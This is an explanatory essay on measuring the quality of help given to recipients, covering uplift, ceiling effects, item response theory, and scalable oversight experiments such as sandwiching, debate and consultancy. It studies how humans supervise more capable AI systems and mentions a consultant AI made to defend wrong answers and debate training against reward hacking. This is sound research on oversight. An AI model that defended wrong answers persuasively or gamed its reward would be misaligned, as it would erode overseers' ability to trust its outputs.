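# Why highly capable recipients hide the quality of the assistance they receive

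## What success with help does and does not reveal

The usual way to judge help, whether it comes from a colleague, a manual, a search engine or another AI, is to look at how well the people or AI systems using it do. This method becomes less informative as users become more capable, because a user who is already good at a task will succeed with poor help almost as often as with excellent help. Their success is therefore weak evidence about the help. Very weak users cause a similar problem, because they may fail whatever help they get.

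*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026) uses the sum 4 × 28 + 15, which is 127, to explain how a language model might treat a wrong answer from a tool. The example works just as well with people. Suppose a maths teacher and a child who has only just started learning multiplication are each given the sum and a calculator, which shows 127 if it is good and 137 if it is faulty. The teacher works the sum out anyway and writes 127 with either calculator, while the child copies the display. Anyone who saw only the teacher's answers could not tell the two calculators apart.

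The teacher and the child are the *recipients*, who receive help and produce the final answer. The calculator is the *adviser*, which could also be a person, a model or a document. *Advice quality* is how good the help is in itself. For a calculator, the obvious measure is the share of sums it gets right. Suppose the good calculator gets 95 out of 100 sums right and the faulty one gets 20.

| Sums right out of 100 (invented figures) | Teacher | Child |
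|---|---|---|
| Alone | 98 | 40 |
| With the good calculator | 99 | 95 |
| With the faulty calculator | 98 | 20 |

The top row shows the *baselines*, which are the recipients' scores without help. *Uplift* is the score with help minus the baseline. The good calculator gives the child an uplift of 55 points and the teacher an uplift of 1. The two calculators differ by 75 points in quality. The child's scores with them also differ by 75 points, but the teacher's differ by only one, which a slip of the pen could produce.

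Two things keep the teacher's uplift small. One is *headroom*, the distance between the baseline and the best possible score, which for the teacher is 2 points, so no calculator could add more than that. The other is *uptake*, which is whether the recipient acts on the advice, and how selectively. The child accepts every answer the calculator displays, while the teacher compares the display with a worked answer and nearly always keeps the worked answer when they differ.

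Headroom limits how much a recipient can gain from help, but not how much it can lose. A tired teacher who began to copy the good calculator would drop from 98 to 95, even though the same calculator would raise the child's score by 55 points. Kawada and Kellis found this pattern in language models, where identical evidence helped weaker models and harmed stronger ones. Whether a recipient accepts a wrong answer can also depend on the particular mistake. The wrong answer 137 ends in the same digit as the right one, so it would pass a hasty check of the last digit, whereas 138 would fail.

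### Advice quality, uplift and joint performance

Someone testing the calculators might want to know how good the advice is, how much it helps a particular recipient (the uplift), or how well the recipient and adviser perform together. Studies often conflate these, but each requires a different measurement. To measure advice quality, the tester can compare the calculator's output with an answer key, without involving a recipient. To measure uplift, the tester has to compare how the same recipient, or similar ones, perform with and without the help. To measure joint performance, the tester only has to mark the final answers, but judging whether the pairing was worthwhile also requires the score of each member alone.

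The three measurements can lead to different conclusions. The teacher with the faulty calculator gets 98 sums right and the child with the good one gets 95, so a tester who compared only those two pairs would prefer the faulty calculator. Medical regulators have long kept the measurements separate. The FDA's *Computer-Assisted Detection Devices Applied to Radiology Images and Radiology Device Data*, the US regulator's guidance on software that marks suspicious areas in scans, has separate headings for the device's standalone performance and its clinical performance.

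In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026), people working alone answered 55.5% of a set of questions correctly. GPT-4o alone answered 71%, and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B only 39%. Despite this 32-point gap between the models, the average uplift was 24 points for people working with GPT-4o and 16 for those working with Llama, with overlapping uncertainty ranges. Uplift was a good measure of how much people gained from talking to each model, but a poor guide to which model knew more.

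A calculator gives everybody the same answer to the same sum, but a chatbot's responses depend partly on the user. Riedl and Weidmann found that people who were better at working out what the AI knew got better responses from it. A score for the model alone therefore leaves out the recipient's contribution to what looks like advice quality.

So a small uplift for an expert may be real and still mislead people about the quality of the help. The teacher's 1-point gain is a good reason for a school not to buy the teacher a calculator. It is not a reason to conclude that the calculator is bad and keep it from the children, because the teacher would have scored almost the same with a calculator that was wrong four times out of five.

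A finding of no uplift has several possible causes. The advice may have been poor, it may have been good but told the recipients only what they already knew, or they may never have acted on it. Beginners may also lack the skill to use good advice. Suppose a child is given the number of people on a school trip, four classes of 28 and 15 adults, and must work out how many 45-seat coaches to book. A child who cannot divide will get this wrong whether given the correct total, 127, or an incorrect one, 137. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) models both extremes in AI supervision, where skill at supervising rises with general ability but stays flat among systems too weak for the task and among systems that have mastered it.

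A person and an AI can together outperform either one alone even if the person never judges the AI's advice. The person only has to answer the questions they know and accept the AI's answers to the rest. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, suggest that this rule may explain some of the gains in an earlier experiment with more hopeful results. If so, those gains came from what the people already knew, and would shrink as the AI became able to answer the same questions.

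*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) reports that leading AI organisations use "uplift" in conflicting ways. The research institute RAND uses it for any increase in human performance from access to AI, while OpenAI has used it for changes between versions of a model. Some writers also reserve the word for improvements. But when uplift is calculated as the score with help minus the score without help, it can be negative, as it is for the child with the faulty calculator (20 minus 40).

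### Where the confusion matters

Experiments on AI oversight, studies of people working with AI, and evaluations of assistants all depend heavily on recipients' results.

In *scalable oversight*, a weaker judge supervises a more capable AI system, often with the help of AI. Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) describes the problem as supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task requires. The recipient of help in these experiments is the judge, a person or weaker model that must decide which answer is right.

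In *debate*, two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question and a judge decides which has won. Irving and colleagues proposed it in *AI safety via debate* (2018), reasoning that a false claim is hard to sustain against an equally able opponent that gains by exposing it. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues train models with a newer form of debate, in which one side writes a solution and the other attacks it.

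In *consultancy*, a single AI argues for one answer and a judge can question it. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues introduced it as a baseline for debate in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) and made the consultant defend the wrong answer half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that an ordinary user deciding whether to believe a chatbot is in much the same position as the judge.

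That half-and-half rule fixes how often the AI consultant backs the right answer at 50%, so a judge who always believes it scores 50%. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cautions that the rule can make consultancy look artificially weak, because the consultant has to defend answers it would not otherwise give. Researchers can avoid this with what Recchia and colleagues call open consultancy, where the consultant picks its own side. But then the consultant is usually right, and a judge can score well by trusting it blindly.

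To find out whether debate is good help, researchers mostly measure how often the judge ends up right. But a judge who already knew the answer will tend to end up right after almost any debate. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, and they record what judges believe before the arguments begin. Two of their model judges, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4, chose correctly about 85% of the time before reading any of the debate, so debate could raise their accuracy by only about 15 points. Michael and colleagues address the same problem by asking about science fiction stories that the judges have not read, so the judges can hardly ever know the answer in advance.

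Which of two methods works better may depend on who is judging. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compares debate with a format in which two AIs try to settle their disagreement step by step. With one pair of AIs, the cooperative format did 6.3% better than debate for the weakest judge and about 3% worse for two stronger ones. The stronger judges had less room to improve, but that cannot explain the result alone, because it would shrink the difference without reversing it. Either the stronger judges benefited more from debate than the weak one did, or their small deficits are noise.

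Human uplift studies influence policy more than any other type of research on people working with AI. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) define these as studies, usually randomised trials, that measure how access to an AI system changes people's performance on a task. They interviewed 16 researchers who run such studies, and seven of the 16 studies discussed concerned misuse, such as help with a biological or cyber attack. If trained biologists gain little from a model in a misuse study, the model may offer little useful information on the subject, or the biologists may already have known what it provided. In the second case, the same model could help a novice a great deal. Under the trial guidelines, researchers are asked to specify participants' expertise because the effects of AI vary substantially with it.

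Paskov and colleagues interviewed a researcher who complained of a related mix-up. Trials measure how well people use an AI system today, while the people deciding whether to release it often need to know how well users will do after a few years of practice. The uplift could change over those years even if the quality of the advice stayed the same, because uptake would change.

The same problem arises in evaluations of assistants when the recipients are AI models. Much of this work concerns *skill packages*, reusable sets of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an AI agent can load for a type of task. The benchmark *SkillsBench* (2026) measures the packages' benefit as the difference between agents' scores with and without them. Some of its tasks are too hard for any model, even with a package loaded. Such tasks cannot distinguish a good package from a bad one, and neither can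 tasks that the models pass without help.

*What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?* (Zhang and Long, 2026) reports that developers have recently begun using the gain on each task to decide which packages to admit and which to retire. This rule could lead them to discard a sound package because the model that tried it was already competent. *SKILLS* (Brett, 2026), a benchmark of telecommunications work, calls the average gain "an unreliable quality signal for capable models". The model with the highest baseline there, 73%, had the smallest average gain, about 5 points, yet it gained 33 points on tasks whose rules appeared only in the package. Each model tried only nine such tasks, once each, so the 33 points represent three extra passes. *FinSkillBench* (2026), which covers investment management, reaches a similar view and recommends reporting gains separately for each level of baseline.

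Strong recipients do not always gain less from help. On *SkillForgeBench* (2026), models with stronger baselines were considerably more likely to turn the guidance into a complete solution when the scoring gave no partial credit. When a task leaves plenty of room for improvement, a recipient may need ability to use good advice at all.

### Rising baselines

These difficulties would matter less if most recipients were beginners, but unaided performance is rising, partly because of practice. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, people checked the facts in AI-written sentences over several rounds. Unaided raters' accuracy rose from 75.1% in the first round to 82.7% in the last. Between those rounds, search results and quoted evidence from an AI assistant made raters more accurate on the sentences the AI was least sure about, but by the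 last round the same kind of help had no detectable benefit. The more likely explanation is a change in the raters rather than in the evidence.

Models improve faster than raters do, so researchers now have to search for tasks that are hard enough. Kenton and colleagues chose mathematics problems on which their model still had room to improve. They contrast this with a concurrent experiment whose model had nearly mastered easier problems. In their view, that near-mastery led the experiment's designers to handicap the model by limiting the length of its reasoning.

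The meaning of "without help" is also changing. AI is now part of many everyday tools, and the people Paskov and colleagues interviewed found it hard to say what a realistic comparison group should be allowed to use. A programmer without an AI assistant still has autocomplete, and perhaps an AI tool that people no longer think of as AI. As these tools improve, the comparison group scores higher, so a new assistant that is as good as an old one will show a smaller uplift.

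## Theory: how ability flattens the effect of advice

Two simple models explain why the teacher's score hardly depended on the calculator. In one, advice moves the recipient up or down a curve that is steep in the middle and flat at the ends. In the other, the recipient and the adviser each try the problem, and the pair succeeds if either does. Both models predict that strong recipients hide the quality of advice. Their predictions for weak recipients differ because the models are based on different assumptions about whether a weak recipient can use a good answer.

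### Advice as a shift in log-odds

The first model comes from *item response theory*, a family of statistical models that estimate people's abilities and the difficulty of questions together. *A visual guide to item response theory* (Partchev, 2004) starts with the simplest of these, the one-parameter logistic model. It puts ability and difficulty on one scale and assumes that the chance of a right answer depends only on the gap between them.

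The scale is *log-odds*, the logarithm of the probability of success divided by the probability of failure. Someone who succeeds half the time has odds of 1 to 1 and log-odds of 0. Someone who succeeds 95% of the time has odds of 19 to 1 and log-odds of 2.94. Advice adds one more term:

log-odds of success = recipient's ability − task difficulty + contribution of advice

Without advice the last term is zero and the rest gives the baseline. Harmful advice makes a negative contribution.

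If x is the whole sum, the probability of success is p = eˣ / (1 + eˣ). Its derivative is eˣ / (1 + eˣ)², which equals p(1 − p). Linacre (2006), in *Bernoulli Trials, Fisher Information, Shannon Information and Rasch*, reaches the same result from the other direction, identifying the logistic curve as the one whose slope at every point is p(1 − p). So a small improvement in advice raises the success rate by roughly the size of the improvement times p(1 − p). That factor is 0.25 at a success rate of 50% and 0.0475 at 95%. An improvement of 0.1 log-odds units therefore adds 2.5 percentage points at 50% and about half a point at 95%.

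The same factor measures how much a tester can learn. *The Basics of Item Response Theory* defines *Fisher information* as the reciprocal of the variance of an estimate, so a test carries more information if repeating it would give estimates that are closer together. For a single question, Partchev gives the information about the examinee's ability as p(1 − p), which is never more than 0.25. Ability and advice enter the sum in the same way, so one trial, meaning one attempt at one task, also carries p(1 − p) of information about the advice, provided that the tester already knows the baseline.

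Advice is harder to assess near the ceiling, even though a success rate near 95% is easier to measure precisely than one near 50%. Linacre points out that the information about the success rate p is 1/(p(1 − p)), which is smallest in the middle and grows towards both ends. But the tester wants to know about the advice, which barely changes p near the ceiling. A formula from Newsom (2025) combines the two effects by dividing the square of the slope by the random variation, p(1 − p). Between 50% and 95%, the random variation falls by a factor of about 5 and the squared slope by a factor of about 28, so the information about the advice ends up about 5 times smaller.

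Information adds up over trials. A hundred trials near a 50% success rate give 25 units of information, so the standard error of the estimated contribution is 1/√25, or 0.2 log-odds. A hundred trials near 95% give 4.75 units, so the standard error rises to 0.46.

The simple sum assumes that ability counts as much with advice as without it, but ability may count for less with advice. Riedl and Weidmann estimate that solo ability worth 1.00 log-odds to people working alone was worth only 0.46 when they worked with AI. Kawada and Kellis measured something similar in nine language models. Once someone proposed one of two answers, the models gave their own earlier preference between the two only 0.20 to 0.65 of its full weight. If strong recipients lose part of their lead when they get help, they sit lower on the curve and hide somewhat less of the assistance's quality than the simple sum implies.

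### How many trials it takes to tell two advisers apart

Suppose good advice adds 1.0 log-odds and poor advice adds 0.2. A recipient with a 50% baseline rises to 73.1% with the good advice and 55.0% with the poor. A recipient with a 95% baseline rises to 98.1% or 95.9%. The difference in advice is 0.8 log-odds for both recipients, but the gap in results is 18.1 percentage points for the first and 2.2 for the second.

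A tester who gives good advice to one group and poor advice to another can work out how many trials each group needs. The usual standard is 80% power at the 5% level, which means an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists and a 5% chance of announcing one if it does not. With success rates p₁ and p₂, the number of trials per group is approximately

(1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

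where 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% power. From the 50% baseline this is 7.85 × 0.444 / 0.0328, or about 106. From the 95% baseline it is 7.85 × 0.0582 / 0.000498, or about 920.

| Baseline | With good advice | With poor advice | Gap in points | Trials per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12.5% | 6.0% | 6.5 | about 310 |
| 35% | 59.4% | 39.7% | 19.7 | about 97 |
| 50% | 73.1% | 55.0% | 18.1 | about 106 |
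| 80% | 91.6% | 83.0% | 8.6 | about 233 |
| 95% | 98.1% | 95.9% | 2.2 | about 920 |

The number of trials grows almost ninefold between the 50% and 95% baselines, although p(1 − p) at those baselines differs by a factor of only about 5. The rest of the increase comes from the advice itself, which pushes an already strong recipient further along the flat part of the curve. The recipient with a 35% baseline needs the fewest trials in the table, because helpful advice carries that recipient across the steep middle of the curve. A 5% baseline needs about a third as many trials as a 95% baseline. If both advisers were harmful, subtracting 1.0 and 0.2 instead of adding them, the figures for those two baselines would swap.

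These numbers are for independent trials that all have the same chance of success. If a few people each answer many questions, the tester will usually need more trials.

Another problem is that strong recipients often get perfect scores on small tests, and a perfect score puts no upper limit on how good the advice was. On a 20-question test, the recipient with the 95% baseline would get every question right 68% of the time with the good advice and 43% of the time with the poor advice, so a perfect score is only weak evidence that the advice was good. Estimates of ability have the same problem. *The Basics of Item Response Theory* notes that the standard method gives an examinee with a perfect score an ability of plus infinity and one with a score of zero an ability of minus infinity, so the software drops both from the analysis.

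### If either partner can solve the problem

A second model describes what the recipient does with the advice, which the logistic model does not cover. It began as an argument about teamwork. In the 1930s, the experimenter Shaw gave puzzles to students working alone and in groups of four, and credited the groups' better results to interaction among their members. Lorge and Solomon (1955), in *Two Models of Group Behavior in the Solution of Eureka-Type Problems*, asked how well the groups would have done without any useful interaction. If each person solves a puzzle with probability p, a group of k people contains at least one solver with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

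On a puzzle about ferrying jealous husbands and their wives across a river, 3 of 21 individuals and 3 of 5 groups succeeded. The formula predicts that 46% of groups would succeed, and with only five groups, chance could easily account for the difference between that and the actual 60%. The groups may have done better than individuals simply because four people are more likely than one to include someone who can solve the puzzle.

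A recipient and an adviser are a group of two with different success rates. If the recipient alone succeeds at a rate s and the adviser is right at a rate a, the pair succeeds at a rate of

1 − (1 − s)(1 − a) = s + (1 − s)a

Replacing one adviser with another therefore changes the pair's success rate by (1 − s) times the difference in the advisers' accuracy. If one adviser is right 80% of the time and the other 40%, a recipient who succeeds 30% of the time alone reaches 86% with the better adviser and 58% with the worse one, a gap of 28 points. A recipient who succeeds 90% of the time alone reaches 98% and 94%, a gap of 4 points.

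Engineers and statisticians call this arrangement a noisy-or gate. In *Psychological and Normative Theories of Causal Power and the Probabilities of Causes*, Glymour (2013) shows that the same gate underlies a leading theory of how people judge whether one thing causes another. An obvious correction is to divide the uplift by 1 − s. For the better adviser, this gives 56/70 with the weaker recipient and 8/10 with the stronger one, both 80%. The correction works in theory, but it magnifies measurement errors. If the measured uplift is off by one point, the estimate of the adviser is off by 1.4 points with the weaker recipient and 10 points with the stronger one.

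The model makes two strong assumptions: that the recipient recognises the right answer whenever either partner has it, and that the two partners' mistakes are unrelated. It also leaves out pairs who solve together what neither could solve alone. For example, none of the 21 individuals solved Shaw's second puzzle, but 3 of the 5 groups did. The formula predicts no group successes in this case, so Lorge and Solomon rejected it for that puzzle and proposed a version in which different members supply different steps. Riedl and Weidmann use the either-partner rate as a benchmark for people working with chatbots. On questions where both partners would probably fail alone, the more skilled collaborators beat this benchmark by about 7 points, though the uncertainty range almost reached zero.

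Kawada and Kellis give a more general formula that does not assume perfect recognition. If P⁺ is the recipient's success rate when the advice is right and P⁻ the rate when it is wrong, an adviser who is right a fraction r of the time produces a success rate of rP⁺ + (1 − r)P⁻. The success rates produced by two advisers therefore differ by (P⁺ − P⁻) times the difference in r. In the either-partner model, P⁺ is 1 and P⁻ is s, so the factor is again 1 − s.

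The child who copies the calculator has a P⁺ of 1 and a P⁻ of 0, so the full 75-point difference between the calculators appears in the child's scores. The teacher's factor is only about 0.013, which reduces that difference to about 1 point. The formula holds only if the recipient treats both advisers alike. A recipient who notices that one calculator keeps making mistakes, and stops looking at it, has a different P⁺ and P⁻ for each calculator.

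### Four mechanisms

The factor P⁺ − P⁻ is the sum of what right advice adds to the recipient's solo rate, P⁺ − s, and what wrong advice takes away from it, s − P⁻. Advice quality hardly shows in the results when both parts are small, and four mechanisms can make them small.

The simplest reason is a lack of headroom (1 − s). The resulting loss of measurable differences is called the *ceiling effect*.

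Headroom does not help if the adviser knows only what the recipient already knows. This is *substitution*, where advice takes the place of knowledge the recipient had anyway. (Riedl and Weidmann use the word differently, for cases where a person adopts an answer that the AI already had.) Suppose a recipient can answer 60 questions out of 100. An adviser who can answer the other 40 could raise the score to 100. An adviser who can answer only the same 60 adds nothing, and neither does one who can answer only 30 of them, as long as the recipient ignores the wrong answers. The last two advisers differ in quality by 30 points, but the recipient scores 60 with either one, leaving 40 points of headroom unused. Real cases lie between these extremes. *The Benefit of Additional Opinions* (Yaniv, 2006) reports that the gain from consulting other people shrinks as their opinions become more correlated.

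Strong recipients can also reject or repair bad advice. Rejecting it reduces the loss from wrong advice to zero, as when the teacher rejected the faulty calculator's 137. Repairing it can turn the loss into a gain. A teacher shown a page of working that ends in 137 might find the mistake, correct it and finish sooner than by starting over.

Of the four mechanisms, this one most reduces what strong recipients' results reveal about the advice, because strong recipients have the most to lose. *Why Causation Need not Follow From Statistical Association* sets out the experimental principle. An experiment can show that something produces an effect only if the effect is not already at its ceiling, and that something prevents an effect only if the effect sometimes occurs without it. Harmful advice therefore cannot be detected from the results of a novice who always fails, but it can be detected from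 an expert's results if the expert follows it. If experts stopped checking advice, a bad adviser would lower their scores and become easy to spot.

Finally, a recipient may fail to use good advice, like the child who could not work out how many coaches to book. P⁺ then stays close to s despite plenty of headroom. Weak recipients fail this way because they do not understand the advice or cannot carry it out, while strong ones may fail because they trust themselves too much.

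### How much weight people give to advice

In *Receiving Other People's Advice* (2004), the psychologist Ilan Yaniv measured the last two mechanisms directly. Students estimated the dates of historical events, saw another person's estimate, and then gave a final answer. Yaniv defined the *weight of advice* as the distance between a student's first and final estimates divided by the distance between the first estimate and the advice.

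One of the questions was when the Suez Canal opened. Suppose a student guesses 1905, sees an adviser's guess of 1830 and settles on 1885. The student has moved 20 of the 75 years between the two guesses, a weight of 0.27, which was also the average in Yaniv's first study. The canal opened in 1869, so the student's error falls from 36 years to 16. The adviser was further from the truth than the student, but the advice still helped because their errors lay on opposite sides of the true date and partly cancelled.

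In that first study, 30 students each answered 15 questions, with a cash bonus for accuracy. Yaniv split them into halves by the accuracy of their first estimates. The more knowledgeable half gave advice a weight of 0.20, and the other half gave it 0.33. Yaniv's explanation is that people can recall the reasons for their own opinion but not the adviser's, and that those who know more can recall more reasons.

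The knowledgeable half of the students and the other half received advice from the same pool, so its average quality was the same for both. The knowledgeable students' average error fell from 46.3 years to 38.9, and the others' from 66.0 to 50.7, although the difference between those improvements could have been due to chance. The difference was clear in a second study, with 48 students, where the knowledgeable half cut their error by 6% and the other half by 27%. Someone who looked only at the knowledgeable students would have concluded that the advice was nearly worthless.

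A ceiling effect cannot explain this, because the knowledgeable half of the second study were still off by 35 years on average before seeing any advice, which left them room to improve. They changed their estimates less, and the advice also added less to what they knew. In the first study, the advisers' average error was about 50 years, slightly worse than that of the knowledgeable half and much better than that of the rest. However, Yaniv sorted students by their errors on the same questions that later measured their improvement. Some of the "less knowledgeable" students had probably just made unlucky guesses, which another person's estimate would tend to correct.

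The knowledgeable students also gave less weight to advice that was far from their own view. In the second study they gave nearby estimates a weight of 0.33 and distant ones 0.17, while the less knowledgeable half showed no such pattern. Discounting distant advice makes sense for people who are usually close to the truth, because it filters out many bad estimates. But it also filters out good advice when they are badly wrong and need it most. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel, in *Exploiting the wisdom of others*, go further and argue that a person's own opinion is a main obstacle to using other people's opinions well.

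People give some weight even to bad advice. In Yaniv's third study, a computer generated advice by moving each of 76 students' own estimates by 15 to 75 years, towards the truth half the time and away from it otherwise. Knowledgeable students gave a weight of 0.27 to 0.33 to advice that pointed towards the truth, depending on its distance from their estimate, and 0.18 to 0.29 to advice that pointed away. They could tell the two apart to some extent, but still moved about a quarter of the way towards misleading advice.

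Results are also a poor measure of whether people gave advice the right weight. Yaniv calculated that the ideal weight in the first study would have averaged 0.44 instead of 0.27. Adding the missing 0.17 to the weight behind every answer would have cut the knowledgeable students' error only from 38.9 years to 37.8, and the others' from 50.7 to 48.1. Considering a second opinion at all had already brought most of the benefit. To measure uptake, a tester has to record what people thought before they saw the advice, as Yaniv did.

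### Why very weak recipients hide advice quality too

The either-partner model has no *floor effect*, in which differences in the quality of help can't be measured because the recipient fails whatever help arrives. In the model, a recipient who knows nothing (s = 0) would show these differences in full, because the factor 1 − s is 1. The child copying the calculator comes close to this. But copying works only when the advice is a finished answer, and much advice is a hint, an explanation or a plan that the recipient still has to carry out.

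A small change to the model makes adviser quality matter less for weak recipients too. Suppose that recipients can use right advice only some of the time, and that the chance rises with their ability. For simplicity, let that chance equal s, the solo success rate, and let wrong advice do no harm. The gap in a recipient's success rate between two advisers is then s(1 − s) times the difference in the advisers' quality. With advisers who are right 80% and 40% of the time, the gap is 3.6 percentage points for a recipient with a solo success rate of 10%, 10 points at 50%, and 3.6 points again at 90%. The exact shape depends on the invented rule, but the gap will peak at intermediate ability under any rule where weak recipients fail to use good advice and strong ones do not need it.

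The logistic model includes a floor effect because the curve's slope, p(1 − p), is as small at 5% as at 95%. Only the difference between ability and difficulty matters in this model, so a recipient is weak or strong only relative to a particular task. An expert moves back to the middle of the curve when tasks get harder, as a beginner does when they get easier.

Because people can guess, a middling success rate does not always mean middling ability. *The Basics of Item Response Theory* gives an example of a five-question test on which guessing alone earns about 1.2 marks, and expected scores hardly change between the lowest abilities on the chart and the average. On a question with two possible answers, someone who understands nothing will still be right half the time. Their success rate gives p(1 − p) its highest possible value, 0.25, but their results contain almost no information about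 an explanation they cannot follow.

Newsom's formula handles this case if the slope takes guessing into account. On two-answer questions, if recipients know the answer with a probability that follows the logistic curve and guess otherwise, the most informative recipient succeeds about 81% of the time instead of 50%. Even with that recipient, one trial gives only 0.09 units of information, about a third of the 0.25 available without guessing, so a tester would need roughly three times as many trials for the same precision.

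### Percentage points and log-odds

Whether beginners or experts gain more from advice can depend on the scale used to measure the gain. Suppose advice raises a beginner's success rate from 40% to 60% and an expert's from 95% to 99%. The beginner gains more in percentage points (20 versus 4), but the expert gains about twice as much in log-odds (1.65 versus 0.81). The expert's larger log-odds gain reflects a drop in failures from 5 in 100 to 1 in 100, while the beginner's failures drop from 60 in 100 to 40.

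Which scale to use depends on the purpose. A school that wants as many right answers as possible should count percentage points, since 20 extra right answers are worth more to it than 4. An airline choosing a checklist for pilots may care more that it eliminates four-fifths of failures. Someone comparing advisers across recipients of different ability has reason to prefer log-odds, because in the logistic model the same advice makes the same contribution for everyone. If that model is right, good advice worth 1.0 log-odds adds 23 points for a recipient at 50% and 3 points for one at 95%. The difference behind a report that "beginners benefited far more" would then reflect only the shape of the curve, since both recipients got the same contribution from the advice.

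Converting scores to log-odds does not recover the lost information. If a recipient who got 99 out of 100 answers right had made one more mistake, the estimated log-odds would fall by 0.70, nearly the 0.8 difference between the good and poor advisers in the worked example. In the middle of the scale, going from 51 right answers to 50 lowers the estimate by only 0.04.

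## Experiments with human overseers

Experiments on scalable oversight need judges who have room to improve and can use the help they get. The experiments also need a trusted source of correct answers, which is hard to find when the AI can answer questions that the people supervising it cannot.

*Sandwiching*, which the AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021, avoids both problems. The experimenter chooses a task that specialists can do but that ordinary participants and the model, each working alone, often get wrong. The participants then try to get reliable work out of the model without help from specialists, who only check the results at the end. The name refers to the model's ability, which lies between the participants' and the specialists'. In Cotra's example, people with no medical training try to make a language model give only sound medical advice. The model was trained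 on more medical research than any doctor has read, but also on discredited studies and uninformed social media posts, so the participants cannot simply trust it.

Specialists do much better than the participants in such an experiment, so the participants have room to improve, and researchers can trust the specialists' judgments as an answer key. This works only while specialists remain better than the model.

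### Anthropic's experiment

Anthropic ran the first test of the idea in 2022, with two simplifications. Participants could chat with the model but not retrain it, and existing answer keys replaced the specialists. One task was MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions largely from practice exams for school pupils, university students and professionals. The other was QuALITY, a set of questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words. Participants had five minutes for each QuALITY question, too little to finish the story, so they had to rely on the model, which had the full text.

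Five people worked on each task. They answered 100 questions with the model's help and then a different 100 without it. The model was a chat assistant with 52 billion parameters, very weak by today's standards.

| Percentage correct | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Model, asked directly | 57.2 | 59.2 |
| Model, with the best prompting method | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| Person with the model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
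| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0 | 93.5 |

People using the model outscored the model alone. They also beat their own unaided scores, by 18 points on MMLU and 28 on QuALITY. Their confidence rose too, sometimes too far. When the participants' combined vote on an MMLU question had the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right 81% of the time.

These averages leave out one person from each task. The two scored 84% and 89% on their own, far above the other participants and the model. Anthropic removed them because sandwiching requires people who lack something the model can supply, and acknowledges that removing them makes it harder to see cases where the model fails to help. The uplifts therefore describe people who start at around 50% or 60%. Someone who scores 84% on MMLU is only 6 points below the estimate for experts, so if all five participants had been that good, the same model would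 probably have appeared to give almost no help.

### Two explanations for the pairs' success

Anthropic's participants said they cross-examined the model by asking for individual facts before asking for an answer, posing each option as a separate true-or-false question, and restarting the conversation to see whether the model would contradict itself. If these methods explain the gains, they are encouraging for oversight, because people could use them on subjects they know little about.

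Recchia and colleagues found a reason for doubt in the transcripts. On MMLU, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages when they answered correctly and 5.6 when they answered incorrectly. Each extra message was associated with 7% lower odds of a correct answer. In Anthropic's repeat of the experiment with a stronger model, Recchia and colleagues found 15% lower odds per message. For someone with a 75% chance of being right, five more messages would correspond to a chance of 68% in the original experiment and 57% in the repeat. Participants who sent no messages were the most accurate. On QuALITY, conversation length had no detectable relation to accuracy.

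Their explanation is that people answered the MMLU questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. A rough calculation shows that this rule could have produced the scores, though not that anyone followed it. Participants working alone scored 57%, which is what they would get if they knew 43% of the answers and picked at random from the four options otherwise. If they instead took the model's answer whenever they did not know, and it was right 57% of the time on those questions too, they would score 76%, close to the actual 75.4%. The close match is partly luck, since the model was probably less accurate on questions that people could not answer. For QuALITY, the same calculation gives 72%, not far below the actual 77%. Recchia and colleagues doubt that the rule was any use there, because people could hardly know the answers to questions about a story they had not finished.

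A simpler explanation for the long conversations is that people ask more when a question is hard. Cross-examining the model might have helped on hard MMLU questions and still left people wrong more often on them than on easy ones.

The evidence is inconclusive. The QuALITY results somewhat support Recchia and colleagues, because hard questions about stories should also have led to longer conversations. But the five-minute limit may have prevented that, and Anthropic thinks the limit largely explains why QuALITY conversations were shorter overall. The length of the MMLU conversations is evidence against simple deference, because someone who only wants the model's answer needs to send one message, and even the successful conversations averaged between four and five messages.

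The same data would allow a better test. Recchia and colleagues report no adjustment for question difficulty, but each participant worked on every question, so an analyst could compare long and short conversations about the same one. If the long ones were still less accurate, the difficulty of the question could not be the reason. Even then, a question that is easy for one person may be hard for another, mostly because one of them knows the answer. Under both explanations, people's own knowledge produced some of the right answers, and the remaining difference is whether questioning the model added anything.

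### Removing the participants' own knowledge

In their own experiments, Recchia and colleagues chose topics that most people know nothing about: contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an artificial language with very few speakers. Every question had two possible answers. The AI answered exactly 75% of the questions correctly, so participants who accepted all its answers would score 75%.

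In the first experiment, 192 people from the recruitment site Prolific answered four questions each with the help of GPT-3.5. They had read a list of the cross-examination methods that Anthropic's participants recommended. Half of them also read an argument by the AI for each of the two answers before the conversation, which amounts to a one-round debate. Participants were right 55% of the time before talking to the AI and 71% of the time afterwards, which was still worse than the AI alone. Those who had read the two arguments scored 73%, and the others scored 69%.

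Each of the 192 participants was asked one question that the AI had answered wrongly when the researchers asked it directly, and 72 of them got it right. Only one of the 72 reported already knowing the answer, so the subjects were unfamiliar, as intended. In 20 of the 72 cases, the AI had switched to arguing for the right answer during the conversation. In another 40, participants had caught the AI contradicting itself or had pieced the answer together from several replies. People can evidently find some of an AI's mistakes in a subject they have never studied. But the overall scores imply that participants also got about 100 questions wrong that the AI had answered correctly, which outweighed the benefit.

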